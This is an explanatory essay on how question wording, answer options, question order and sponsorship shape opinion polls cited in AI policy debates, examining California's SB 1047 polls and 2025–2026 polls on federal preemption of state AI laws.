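# Question wording and sponsorship effects in surveys used to justify AI policy

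## How a survey answer is made and how it reaches AI policy

Opinion surveys on artificial intelligence record what members of the public, or groups of specialists, say about the technology and what governments and companies should do with it. Lawmakers cite them when they argue for a bill, campaign groups commission them, and AI developers use some of them to decide how their systems should behave. AI SHARE, a database that researchers at Purdue University built with colleagues elsewhere, holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies dated 2014 to 2023. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on it for their review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, and found general public support for regulating AI. They also warned that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when.

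The sponsor of a survey is the body that pays for it, not the polling firm that runs it. The topline is the set of overall percentages for each question, before any breakdown by age, party or other group. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed. Results of 60 to 25 and 40 to 5 both give +35, so readers also need the two percentages. Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others. To measure the effect of a frame, researchers use a split ballot, in which they give randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of a question. Because the groups are random, a gap between them that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

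### Four stages, four places to go wrong

The usual account of how people answer survey questions comes from the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. In *Background Papers*, written for a project on cognitive science and survey methods, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues divided the task into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response.

When an interviewer asks a woman whether she has seen a doctor in the past two weeks, she first has to understand the question. "The past two weeks" might mean the last fourteen days or this calendar week plus the one before. She then has to recall her visits, though she may remember two similar appointments as one. If she remembers an appointment but not its date, she has to judge whether it falls inside the period, and people tend to place emotionally striking events too close to the present. Finally, she has to give an answer, and she may leave out a visit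 that embarrasses her or count a phone call because the interviewer seems to want her to report something.

Her doctor's records could settle that question, but no comparable record exists for an opinion. If the interviewer next asks whether she supports a state law requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI models, she has to decide what "AI" covers, and may picture a chatbot or a factory robot. She may recall last week's news story about a faked video, which has little to do with the tests. She then has a few seconds to weigh that story against, say, a general dislike of red tape. If the only options are "support" and "oppose", her half-formed leaning becomes "support", and in the topline it looks the same as the answer of an engineer who has read the bill.

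Respondents sometimes skip stages or go through them out of order, and some have an answer ready before the interviewer finishes reading the question. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, judged that the model still generates useful research but needs to be supplemented by two other accounts. One deals with satisficing, or doing just enough to get through the questionnaire. The other treats the interview as a conversation, with the social pressures that conversations bring.

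### Answers from people with no opinion

Some respondents may have no opinion to retrieve. The American political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem using data from 1956, 1958 and 1960, when interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions. Individuals' answers correlated only weakly from one round to the next, at 0.3 to 0.5, while the national totals barely moved. If people were really changing their minds, the changes in each direction must have almost cancelled out. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, though drifting opinions should agree less over a longer gap. Converse concluded that many respondents had no view and picked a side out of courtesy or to hide their ignorance. He called these answers nonattitudes.

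Converse's model assumed that each person either held a fixed opinion or guessed. Someone who guesses at random between two sides will repeat their earlier answer half the time, so if 20 percent of a sample switch sides, about 40 percent were guessing. The model fitted one question (whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business) almost perfectly and the others only roughly. Critics such as Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews and argued that people had stable attitudes, which the questions measured imprecisely. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute and found good support for hidden nonattitudes, but not for Converse's division of people into two groups. He thought people were spread along a continuum, from no attitude at all, through loose and changeable ones, to firm convictions.

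The most direct evidence that people will answer without an opinion comes from questions about things that don't exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which was fictitious, should be repealed. According to Smith, 33 percent took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions" and thought social pressure contributed to them, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) notice. When the researchers began by offering people a chance to say they had no opinion, the share taking sides fell to around one in ten.

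Jones recounts in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that the polling firm YouGov later repeated the question in Britain. This time 18 percent gave an opinion, split evenly. YouGov also told some respondents that Conservative politicians wanted repeal and others that Labour politicians did. When no party was named, 12 percent of Labour voters supported repeal and 11 percent opposed it. The split was 10 to 24 among Labour voters told that Conservatives wanted repeal, and 19 to 4 among those told that Labour politicians did. These subgroups are small and the margins of error wide, but the pattern does not look random.

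People who guess like this seem to take clues from a law's name. In the United States, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure banking law. Many of those who gave an opinion seem to have reasoned that a law with that name must fight inflation, and supported it because they opposed inflation. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked a British sample about an invented Monetary Control Bill. Fifteen percent gave an opinion, with supporters outnumbering opponents two to one. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion, while people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to, perhaps because they felt they ought to have a view. An AI bill with "safety" or "innovation" in its title offers respondents the same sort of clue.

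People also give opinions on things that don't exist in online surveys, where no interviewer is waiting for an answer. In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked members of a German online panel to rate six organisations they had made up. Among respondents who saw only "mostly positive" and "mostly negative", and who had to click "continue" to skip, about 85 percent gave an opinion of the "Environmental Court", and 69 percent viewed it favourably. A randomly chosen half also saw a "don't know" option, and 48 percent of that group viewed the court favourably. For the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no clue to what it does, the share giving an opinion fell from about 40 percent to 8 percent. Across all six organisations, the "don't know" option lowered the share giving an opinion by roughly 35 percentage points.

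Andersen and colleagues also timed the answers, which took about three seconds on average, and found that quicker ones were more often pseudo-opinions. They interpret this as a sign of low effort rather than careful guessing. The effect is small, around one percentage point per second for a given person, and people hesitating before they skip a question would produce the same pattern. The effect of the "don't know" option is much harder to explain in another way.

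### Answers from people with too many opinions

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman started from the same instability as Converse but came to a different conclusion. They used interviews with the same Americans in January and June 1980. On whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, about 41 percent were on the cooperative side in January and about 43 percent in June. Only about half of the respondents fell in the same category both times, compared with the roughly 30 percent expected by chance, so the similar totals made individual answers look more stable than they were.

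Zaller and Feldman thought most of these people were ambivalent, not empty-headed. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration", and most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. A question brings a few of these to mind, especially those that the questionnaire or recent events have just raised, and the respondent answers from those few. They cite a man from Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews about equality who thought the rich mostly undeserving, was angry at "welfare cheats", and could not decide whether government should guarantee incomes. He would have answered a pollster's yes-or-no question, but his answer would have depended on which considerations came to mind that day.

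Suppose a man has ten considerations about an AI safety bill, six for it and four against, and he answers with the majority of whichever three come to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, he says yes two times in three. He gives the same answer in two separate interviews only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if he answered by tossing a coin. Now suppose the questionnaire mentions one of his considerations just beforehand, which tells him nothing new but makes it certain to be among the three. His chance of saying yes rises to 83 percent if that consideration is in favour of the bill and falls to 42 percent if it is against.

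An earlier question can substantially change answers to a later one. In a Cold War split ballot that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 percent among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question presumably made respondents think about fairness.

Zaller later wrote that his model leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape, such as those of "issue publics", the people who care about one particular subject. Many people may now have a firm attitude to AI in general because they use it at work or fear for their jobs, but that doesn't mean they have one about third-party audits.

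### Measuring an opinion and making one

Most surveys measure some existing opinions and help create others. Respondents who held a view before the interview would give largely the same answers if a pollster reworded the question, added a "don't know" option or came back in six months. Other respondents build their answers from what the questionnaire gives them, so their answers change when it does. A single topline cannot show the proportions, but a split ballot can give some idea of them.

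Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022, *Putting Things in Context*) ran a survey experiment at the polling firm HarrisX with about 12,000 American adults. They asked about four subjects on which they expected most people to need some background. Some respondents saw only the question, while others first read a neutral, positive or negative explanation. The figures below are the percentages of respondents who supported, opposed or were unsure.

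| Subject | Bare question | After neutral explanation | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (the EU's data protection law) | 45 / 9 / 46 | 69 / 7 / 25 | +36 to +62 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 41 / 26 / 33 | 54 / 20 / 25 | +15 to +34 |
| Blockchain regulation | 28 / 21 / 50 | 41 / 21 / 38 | +7 to +20 |
| Plant-based meat | 32 / 25 / 42 | 35 / 28 / 38 | +7 to +7 |

Negative explanations also raised support, by 15 points for the GDPR and 9 for blockchain regulation. The slant of the texts alone would not explain this. Some unsure people seem to have taken any explanation as a reason to say yes. The exact sizes of the effects are not very reliable, because Chung and colleagues could not make the texts equally strong and some texts mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. But blockchain regulation is a fair stand-in for many AI questions, because it concerns a technology that most respondents know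 only vaguely, and a neutral description nearly tripled net support for it.

Even asking people for their reasons can change their later answers. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) had some of their 2,243 respondents answer questions on immigration and tariffs and then explain their answers to an AI interviewer. When those respondents were asked the same questions again later in the survey, their answers moved further from the middle of the scale.

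An answer created during a survey can still be useful. A pollster who explains a bill and then asks about it estimates what people would say after hearing that explanation. That is worth knowing if people are going to hear it, though in a real campaign they would also hear from the other side.

### From sponsor to lawmaker

Many people make choices that shape a survey percentage before it reaches a legislator. The sponsor picks the subject and hires a polling firm. Together they write questions and answer options to measure a construct, which is an attitude or belief such as concern about AI risk. The firm finds respondents, either by random selection or from a panel of volunteers, and weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and region. The resulting overall percentages are called the topline. The sponsor decides which results to publish, a press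 officer picks one for the headline, and journalists and lobbyists shorten it further.

The exact wording of a question is easily lost as a survey result is passed along, because it takes the most space to repeat. A press officer working from HarrisX's neutral version of the blockchain question could truthfully write that Americans back regulation by two to one. Readers would not learn that 38 percent were unsure, or that support was 28 percent among people who had read no explanation.

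By the time polling reaches a policy debate, policymakers can cite it without identifying the poll. In August 2024 California's legislature was considering several AI bills, four of them carried by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee. In KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session*, she said that the public was on board and that "this is polling at astronomical rates". She named no poll, and "this" could have meant AI regulation in general or her own bills, one of which dealt with digital replicas of dead people and another with discrimination by automated decision tools.

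The reporter followed her remark with a Pew Research Center finding that 67 percent of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. That is a clear majority, though not an astronomical one. It also can't be used to test her claim, because Pew surveyed Americans who knew of chatbots, not Californians at large, and asked which of two failures worried them more. Someone who fears weak regulation may still dislike a particular bill.

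Bauer-Kahan may well have been right about the direction of opinion, and the surveys that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed support that view. But legislators vote on the text of particular bills, and most voters will only ever see a summary of that text. Polls on SB 1047, the bill that drew the loudest industry opposition that session, tested such summaries.

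## How the description of a bill changes support for it

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and hire outside auditors. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

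In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, found 59 percent of Californians in favour of the bill and 20 percent against. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll with 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. A September poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Net support in the three polls was +39, -18 and +37.

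### Three descriptions of one bill

Each poll described the bill in its own paragraph. The July paragraph appears in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), AIPI's list of questions and toplines. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the August paragraph, which Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, used. The September paragraph appears in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

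| | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models in California" |
| What they must do | Safety tests | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety protocols, audits, certifying compliance |
| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm, if precautions were poor | Potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines | Civil actions by the Attorney General |
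| New state body | Not mentioned | An agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | A board "to regulate these AI models" |
| Harm to prevent | Catastrophic harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Arguments | Supporters, then opponents | Opponents only | Opponents, then supporters |
| Support / oppose | 59 / 20 | 28 / 46 | 62 / 25 |
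| Net support | +39 | -18 | +37 |

The descriptions in the July and August polls can be checked against the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. The Attorney General could seek a fine for a violation even if nobody had been hurt. The fine could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

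AIPI's July paragraph left that last part out and mentioned liability only for developers whose models caused catastrophic harm, which made the bill sound milder than it was. The omission probably did not win the bill much support, though. In a poll on August 4 and 5, reported in AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17 percent wanted companies held liable only afterwards. The July paragraph also left out a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. When AIPI asked about eight elements of the bill one at a time, the office was the least popular, with 53 percent for it and 13 percent against.

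The August paragraph has bigger problems. Its figure for the fines is defensible, since 30 percent of $100 million is $30 million. But a company facing a fine that large would normally have spent over $100 million training one model. Garrison Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that this was more than the estimated cost of any model then known. Most people would not picture such a company as a small startup. The fine-tuning clause could cover a few cheaper projects, but its threshold of 3×10^25 operations is still an enormous amount of computing.

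The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" also has little basis in the bill's text. The Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance that developers had to "consider", and the fines were for breaking duties set out in the bill. Developers would have written their own safety plans. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. That is true of the fines and the new state body, but of little else in the question.

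Some criticism of the August poll was also wrong. Lovely objected that the Attorney General could sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. That was roughly true after the August 15 amendments, which Tech Policy Press lists, but Bold Decision interviewed people from August 9 to 12, when the state could still have fined a developer for a violation that harmed nobody.

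By September the legislature had removed the Frontier Model Division and criminal penalties for perjury from the bill and limited the large percentage-based fines. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have imposed those fines only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The joint poll's phrase "civil actions for violations" is vague but accurate, because the Attorney General could still seek a court order when no harm had occurred. Its phrase "state board to regulate these AI models" slightly overstates the role of the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations that another agency drafted, mainly on which models the law covered.

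That error works against the bill, but AIPI and Ball also helped it in the same question by giving its full name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The name is as encouraging a clue for respondents as the name of the Monetary Control Act was.

### How much of the gap comes from wording

Net support in August was 57 points lower than in July and 55 points lower than in September. These polls were not a split ballot, so the differences cannot all be attributed to wording. AIPI's toplines describe the July sample as "California respondents", but its press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, calls them voters. The other two samples were of likely voters. AIPI offered "not sure" as an answer in July, where Bold Decision offered "neutral". Just before its question on the bill, Bold Decision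 also told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The bill also changed between August and September.

Several of these differences can't explain very much, however. AIPI's early August poll found 65 percent in favour and 25 percent against, a net +40. Bold Decision started interviewing four days after that poll ended, and the text of the bill had not changed. The joint poll also interviewed likely voters and still found strong support. Even if all 26 percent who chose "neutral" in Bold Decision's poll had been supporters, the result would have been 54 to 46, or +8, still about 30 points below the other polls.

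A more direct hint that the description matters most comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which had formally backed the bill, commissioned the survey in May. Respondents read that companies building "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" would have to test them before release. If the tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. Of the 800 likely voters surveyed, 77 percent were in favour.

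Four months later, Economic Security Project Action, another of the bill's backers, used almost the same paragraph in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). It surveyed 1,136 registered voters from across the United States, recruited from YouGov's online panel rather than California's voter file. Of these, 78 percent supported the bill and 12 percent opposed it. The result was nearly the same as before, despite the different population and a summer of public argument. A single match could be chance, but it is what one would expect if most people were reacting to the paragraph in front of them.

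That paragraph was also broadly accurate, with no false claim like the one about startups, but it left out the audits, the new state body, the size of the fines and every argument against the bill. Net support was +66, 29 points higher than AIPI and Ball found in the same week with arguments from both sides. Some of that gap may come from differences between Californians and other Americans. Still, a sponsor can apparently raise measured support a great deal just by leaving information out.

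It is harder to say which words lowered support in August. The warning that companies would leave California cannot be the whole explanation, because AIPI's July respondents read a similar warning and still backed the bill three to one. The warning is also weak, since The American Prospect notes that the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in the state. Support was probably lower because Bold Decision gave people no reason to want the bill. Its paragraph never mentioned safety, testing or any danger from AI, so respondents who did not already know what SB 1047 was for had only fines and lost jobs to consider.

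The polls also gave different results on whether California should regulate AI at all, even though these questions were much shorter. Rosenblatt asked whether policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal or the state level, and 51 percent chose federal while 25 percent chose state. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 47 percent wanted California to lead while 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act. Someone can consistently prefer a federal law but accept a state law if no federal one is coming. But a lobbyist could quote either result as the public's view on states' role in AI policy.

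### Support that shrinks during the interview

The same people can appear more or less supportive of a bill at different points in one survey. At the start of AIPI's July survey, 59 percent of respondents supported SB 1047. They then considered eight elements of the bill and reread the arguments for and against it. When AIPI next asked whether their representatives should vote for the bill, 47 percent said yes. Asked whether Newsom should sign it, 52 percent said yes.

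The opponents' arguments do not seem to have won these people over, because opposition also fell, from 20 percent on the first question to 15 percent on the legislators' vote and 14 percent on Newsom's signature. "Not sure" answers rose from 22 percent to 38 and 34 percent, respectively. Net support slipped to +32 on the vote but hardly changed on the signature (+38). Many people seem to have liked the idea of the bill without feeling able to tell a legislator what to do about it. The 38 percent who were unsure about the vote may be a more useful guide to how firm public opinion is than the 59 percent who supported the bill on the first question.

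In the September poll, opposition did grow. Respondents first supported the bill by 62 to 25 percent. AIPI and Ball then presented further arguments, including the claims that laws should focus on AI's current harms and that long-term risks are a national matter. When asked whose arguments they agreed with, 54 percent sided with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. Respondents then saw a list of supporters that included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Los Angeles Times, and a list of critics that included Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. After that, the split was 48 to 33, and net support had fallen from +37 to +26 to +15.

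Most of the last drop came from Democrats. The share siding with supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent among Democrats once the names appeared, but went from 46 to 47 percent among Republicans. That makes sense if Democrats noticed Pelosi on one side and Musk on the other, much as party names swayed YouGov's British respondents. But the arguments changed along with the names, and everyone saw the questions in the same order, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the names. Agreeing with one side's arguments is also not quite the same as supporting a bill.

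The September sequence is probably closer to a real campaign than any single question, because voters rarely read a neutral description of a bill and instead hear that somebody they like or dislike supports it. Supporters of SB 1047 still outnumbered opponents after the names appeared, so the -18 in August looks like a poor guide to what Californians would have thought of the actual bill.

### What randomised experiments find

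Unlike these polls, an experiment can isolate the effect of information. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, analysed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A control group read nothing. Others read a short text about how AI could cut energy use in buildings, or one warning that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist for some readers and to a news article for others, but the source made almost no difference.

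Respondents then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 to 100. The control group's average was mildly favourable, at 8.5. The positive text raised ratings by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered them by 29.4, making the average unfavourable, at about -21.

Opinions on regulation moved far less. On a similar scale, the control group's support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2, though the latter result was not statistically significant. The average stayed well on the side of regulation in every group. Support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling changed more, rising 15.4 points with the positive text. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this was because the text was about energy use in buildings, which the subsidy also targeted.

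In a May 2024 survey experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some respondents read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, policing and education. Others read one on its risks in the same areas, and a control group saw only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised people's expectations of AI's impact by 0.40 and the risks article lowered them by 0.80. The benefits article raised support for further AI development by 0.24, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67. The risks article also raised the importance people placed on federal regulation of AI by 0.21, while the benefits article had no significant effect on it.

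The negative text had similar effects in both experiments, moving beliefs about AI's impact by about 13 to 15 percent of the scale's full range and views on regulation by about 3 percent. Both experiments excluded people who rushed through, so the effects could be smaller in an ordinary sample, where some respondents skim. Shorter messages have smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested single sentences, and support for developing AI was 59 percent after a positive one, 55 percent after a negative one and 58 percent with neither.

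One paragraph could swing net support for SB 1047 by more than 50 points, even though a whole article about the dangers of AI barely changes views on regulation. In the experiments, people read different background material and then answered the same question about regulation, whereas the polls changed the description of the bill that people were judging. Someone who favours safety tests for giant models and opposes ruinous fines for startups could have said yes in July and no in August without changing their mind.

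The August result therefore suggests that Californians disliked the proposal Bold Decision described, and is not good evidence that their views on AI regulation are fickle. To separate the effect of framing from that of misdescription, a pollster could run a split ballot with a third description that is as hostile as the Chamber's but omits the references to startups and bureaucrats' orders.

### Is there a neutral description?

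The final bill opens with an official digest from the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal office, which describes the bill without arguing for it. But the digest is several hundred words of legal prose, too long for a survey question, and it omits the facts that the two sides fought over most. It refers to a "covered model, as defined" without mentioning the $100 million threshold, so a respondent who read all of it would still not know whether the bill applied to startups. It also refers to a civil action "as provided" without giving the size of the fines.

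Other official documents favor one side. A California Assembly committee analysis says that its proposed amendments would make the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight". Independent commentary has the same problem. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) is useful for checking claims about the bill's text, including the claim that the bill covered small businesses, but it focuses on opponents' errors.

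For the joint poll, people on opposite sides agreed on the wording instead. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* as an adversarial collaboration to find a fair version. This approach guards well against a sentence like the one about startups, since the other side can veto it. It works less well for deciding which arguments belong in the question. The Chamber would surely have chosen an argument about jobs, but the opponents' case in the first question was that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. That argument is serious, but it probably means little to a voter who has never heard of open-source AI.

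Supporters also have to choose which harms to mention. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and serious crimes by AI systems acting with little supervision. A short question has room for one or two of these, and the choice may affect the answer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about human extinction had the least. A pollster who wanted the highest possible support for an AI bill might therefore do better to mention children than bioweapons, even though SB 1047 was about bioweapons.

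There is probably no single neutral description of a bill like this one, but accuracy is much easier to check than neutrality. Pollsters can state the threshold and the penalty in numbers, say what the bill is meant to prevent, and let each side choose its own best argument. They can run a split ballot of different accurate versions and publish all the results. If support is similar across those versions, the exact wording matters less.

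The same problem comes up with newer bills. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (July 2026) reported that 75 percent of Massachusetts voters strongly or somewhat supported a proposal that included safety frameworks for major AI developers. That figure is close to California's result for a description with no opposing arguments, and well above California's July and September results for descriptions that included them. Legislators need to read the description voters were given to know whether it, too, left out opposing arguments.

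## How answer options and question order change results

Even after describing a policy fairly, a pollster must decide which answers to offer and what people hear before the question. Both decisions mattered in 2025, when American groups polled voters on whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Lawyers use the term preemption for a federal law that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. On May 22 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year preemption of state AI laws. By late June, supporters and opponents of preemption each had a poll in which most voters seemed to agree with them.

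TechNet, a network of technology executives, had complained about incompatible state AI bills. For TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". They chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. After questions about China, startups and the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures, the same voters were asked to choose again and favored the national policy by 76% to 24%.

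Two weeks later YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they would support Congress blocking states from regulating AI for ten years. Eighteen percent said they would, 55 percent were opposed and 27 percent chose "not sure". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank whose scholars had criticised the House provision, published these results in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). In May, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had found that 59 percent were opposed and 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025).

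### A national policy or no state laws

The Institute for Family Studies' question was close to what the House had passed. The provision would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems (quoted in Mahoning Matters), and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that it included no federal replacement. TechNet asked who should write AI policy, on the assumption that somebody would. A voter who wants one good federal law has good reason to choose TechNet's national policy and to oppose ten years without state or federal law.

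If 71 percent of voters would choose a national policy and 55 percent would oppose the ten-year block, at least 26 percent would do both, because the two figures add up to 126 percent. The true overlap is probably larger. In TechNet's survey, 70 percent agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", so many people who chose a national policy may not have thought it would exclude the states.

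Both majorities can therefore be real. But TechNet's result is poor evidence that voters support what the House passed, and the Institute for Family Studies' result doesn't mean they want fifty different sets of rules.

### The options left off the list

TechNet's question was a forced choice, meaning it offered set alternatives with no neutral or "don't know" answer. People tend to choose from the listed answers even when they can give a different one. In the 1980s Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and only about 2 percent named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group heard those four listed and could still name something else, but 60 percent picked one of the four.

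TechNet's respondents could not give an answer that wasn't listed, such as a federal minimum that states could add to. Later polls offered more of these possibilities. In November 2025, when Republican leaders wanted to put preemption into the annual military spending bill, Morning Consult repeated the original question for TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, polled likely voters within the same four days for its *National AI Toplines* (2025). YouGov's survey for the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* asked specifically about the military bill. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) each provide another result.

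| Poll | Choices, in order | Result (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy / 50 state policies | 71 / 29 | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Support / oppose blocking states for ten years | 18 / 55 | 27 |
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy / 50 state policies | 71 / 29 | Not offered |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | National standard only / federal minimum plus state rules | 34 / 53 | 13 |
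| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Support / oppose blocking states through the military bill | 19 / 57 | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Federal government / states should take the lead | 52 / 15 | 33 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | No state rules / state rules until Congress acts / state rules | 16 / 50 / 20 | 14 |

The best comparison is between the two November polls that offered a national option. A single national policy got 71 percent when the alternative was fifty separate state policies, but 34 percent when the alternative was a federal minimum with room for state rules. Other differences between the polls may explain some of this gap. Demand Progress included "not sure" as an answer and first asked several questions about Donald Trump and the Republican plan. Only 1,529 of its 2,257 respondents answered the question about a national policy. The partisan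 questions probably didn't change the result much, because voters in the same poll had favoured letting states make their own AI laws by 52 to 35 percent before any mention of Trump.

It is less clear what voters want once Congress has acted. Half of AIPI's respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, which suggests that they would accept preemption after that. But when Demand Progress asked about a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, 56 percent still wanted states to be able to add their own rules, while 31 percent would have stopped them. AIPI's list had no obvious option for people who wanted both a federal law and state additions to it, and the middle option may have looked like a sensible compromise. Congress would have to decide whether to allow such additions in any serious preemption bill.

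Preemption also seems to draw less opposition when a pollster attaches it to a candidate. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and found that 62 percent of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. They then randomly varied the party and AI policy of a hypothetical candidate. Nationally, Republican-aligned voters were fairly neutral about candidates who backed limits on state regulation, but those in strongly Republican states disliked such candidates.

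The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (May 2026) added polls from the districts of two members of Congress who were working on a preemption bill. Opposition was 56 percent in Jay Obernolte's district and 63 percent in Lori Trahan's. However, the press release describes the bill as an effort to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk, which few people would support.

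AIPI's June 2026 survey shows how support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. It compared three policies in pairs: no regulation of AI systems, mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, and a temporary ban on building more powerful ones. The ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17 and lost to safety measures by 66 to 21. A campaign for the ban could truthfully report that it led by 46 points, while a campaign against it could report that it trailed by 45. The answers are consistent with a single ranking, in which safety measures came first, the ban second and no regulation last, but one pair alone would not have shown this.

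A longer list of answers can also mislead if it splits one side's support. In a December 2025 poll, Fox News asked who should oversee AI, and 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. States finished ahead of Congress, although they trailed the federal government by 37 points in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey. Adding Congress and the president together puts federal oversight first, at 35 percent. Many of the people who chose the industry would presumably have picked another answer if the industry had not been on the list.

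### Undecided respondents

TechNet's topline shows no undecided voters on its main question because the question didn't offer an undecided option. On the survey's agree-or-disagree questions, which did include "don't know/no opinion", between 17 and 23 percent chose it. If 19 percent had done so on the main question, drawn proportionally from both sides, the result would have been about 58 to 23, still a clear majority but a smaller one.

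The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the Institute for Family Studies had dropped its unsure respondents, it could have reported that 75 percent of voters with an opinion opposed the ten-year block, 20 points higher than the share it reported with "not sure" included.

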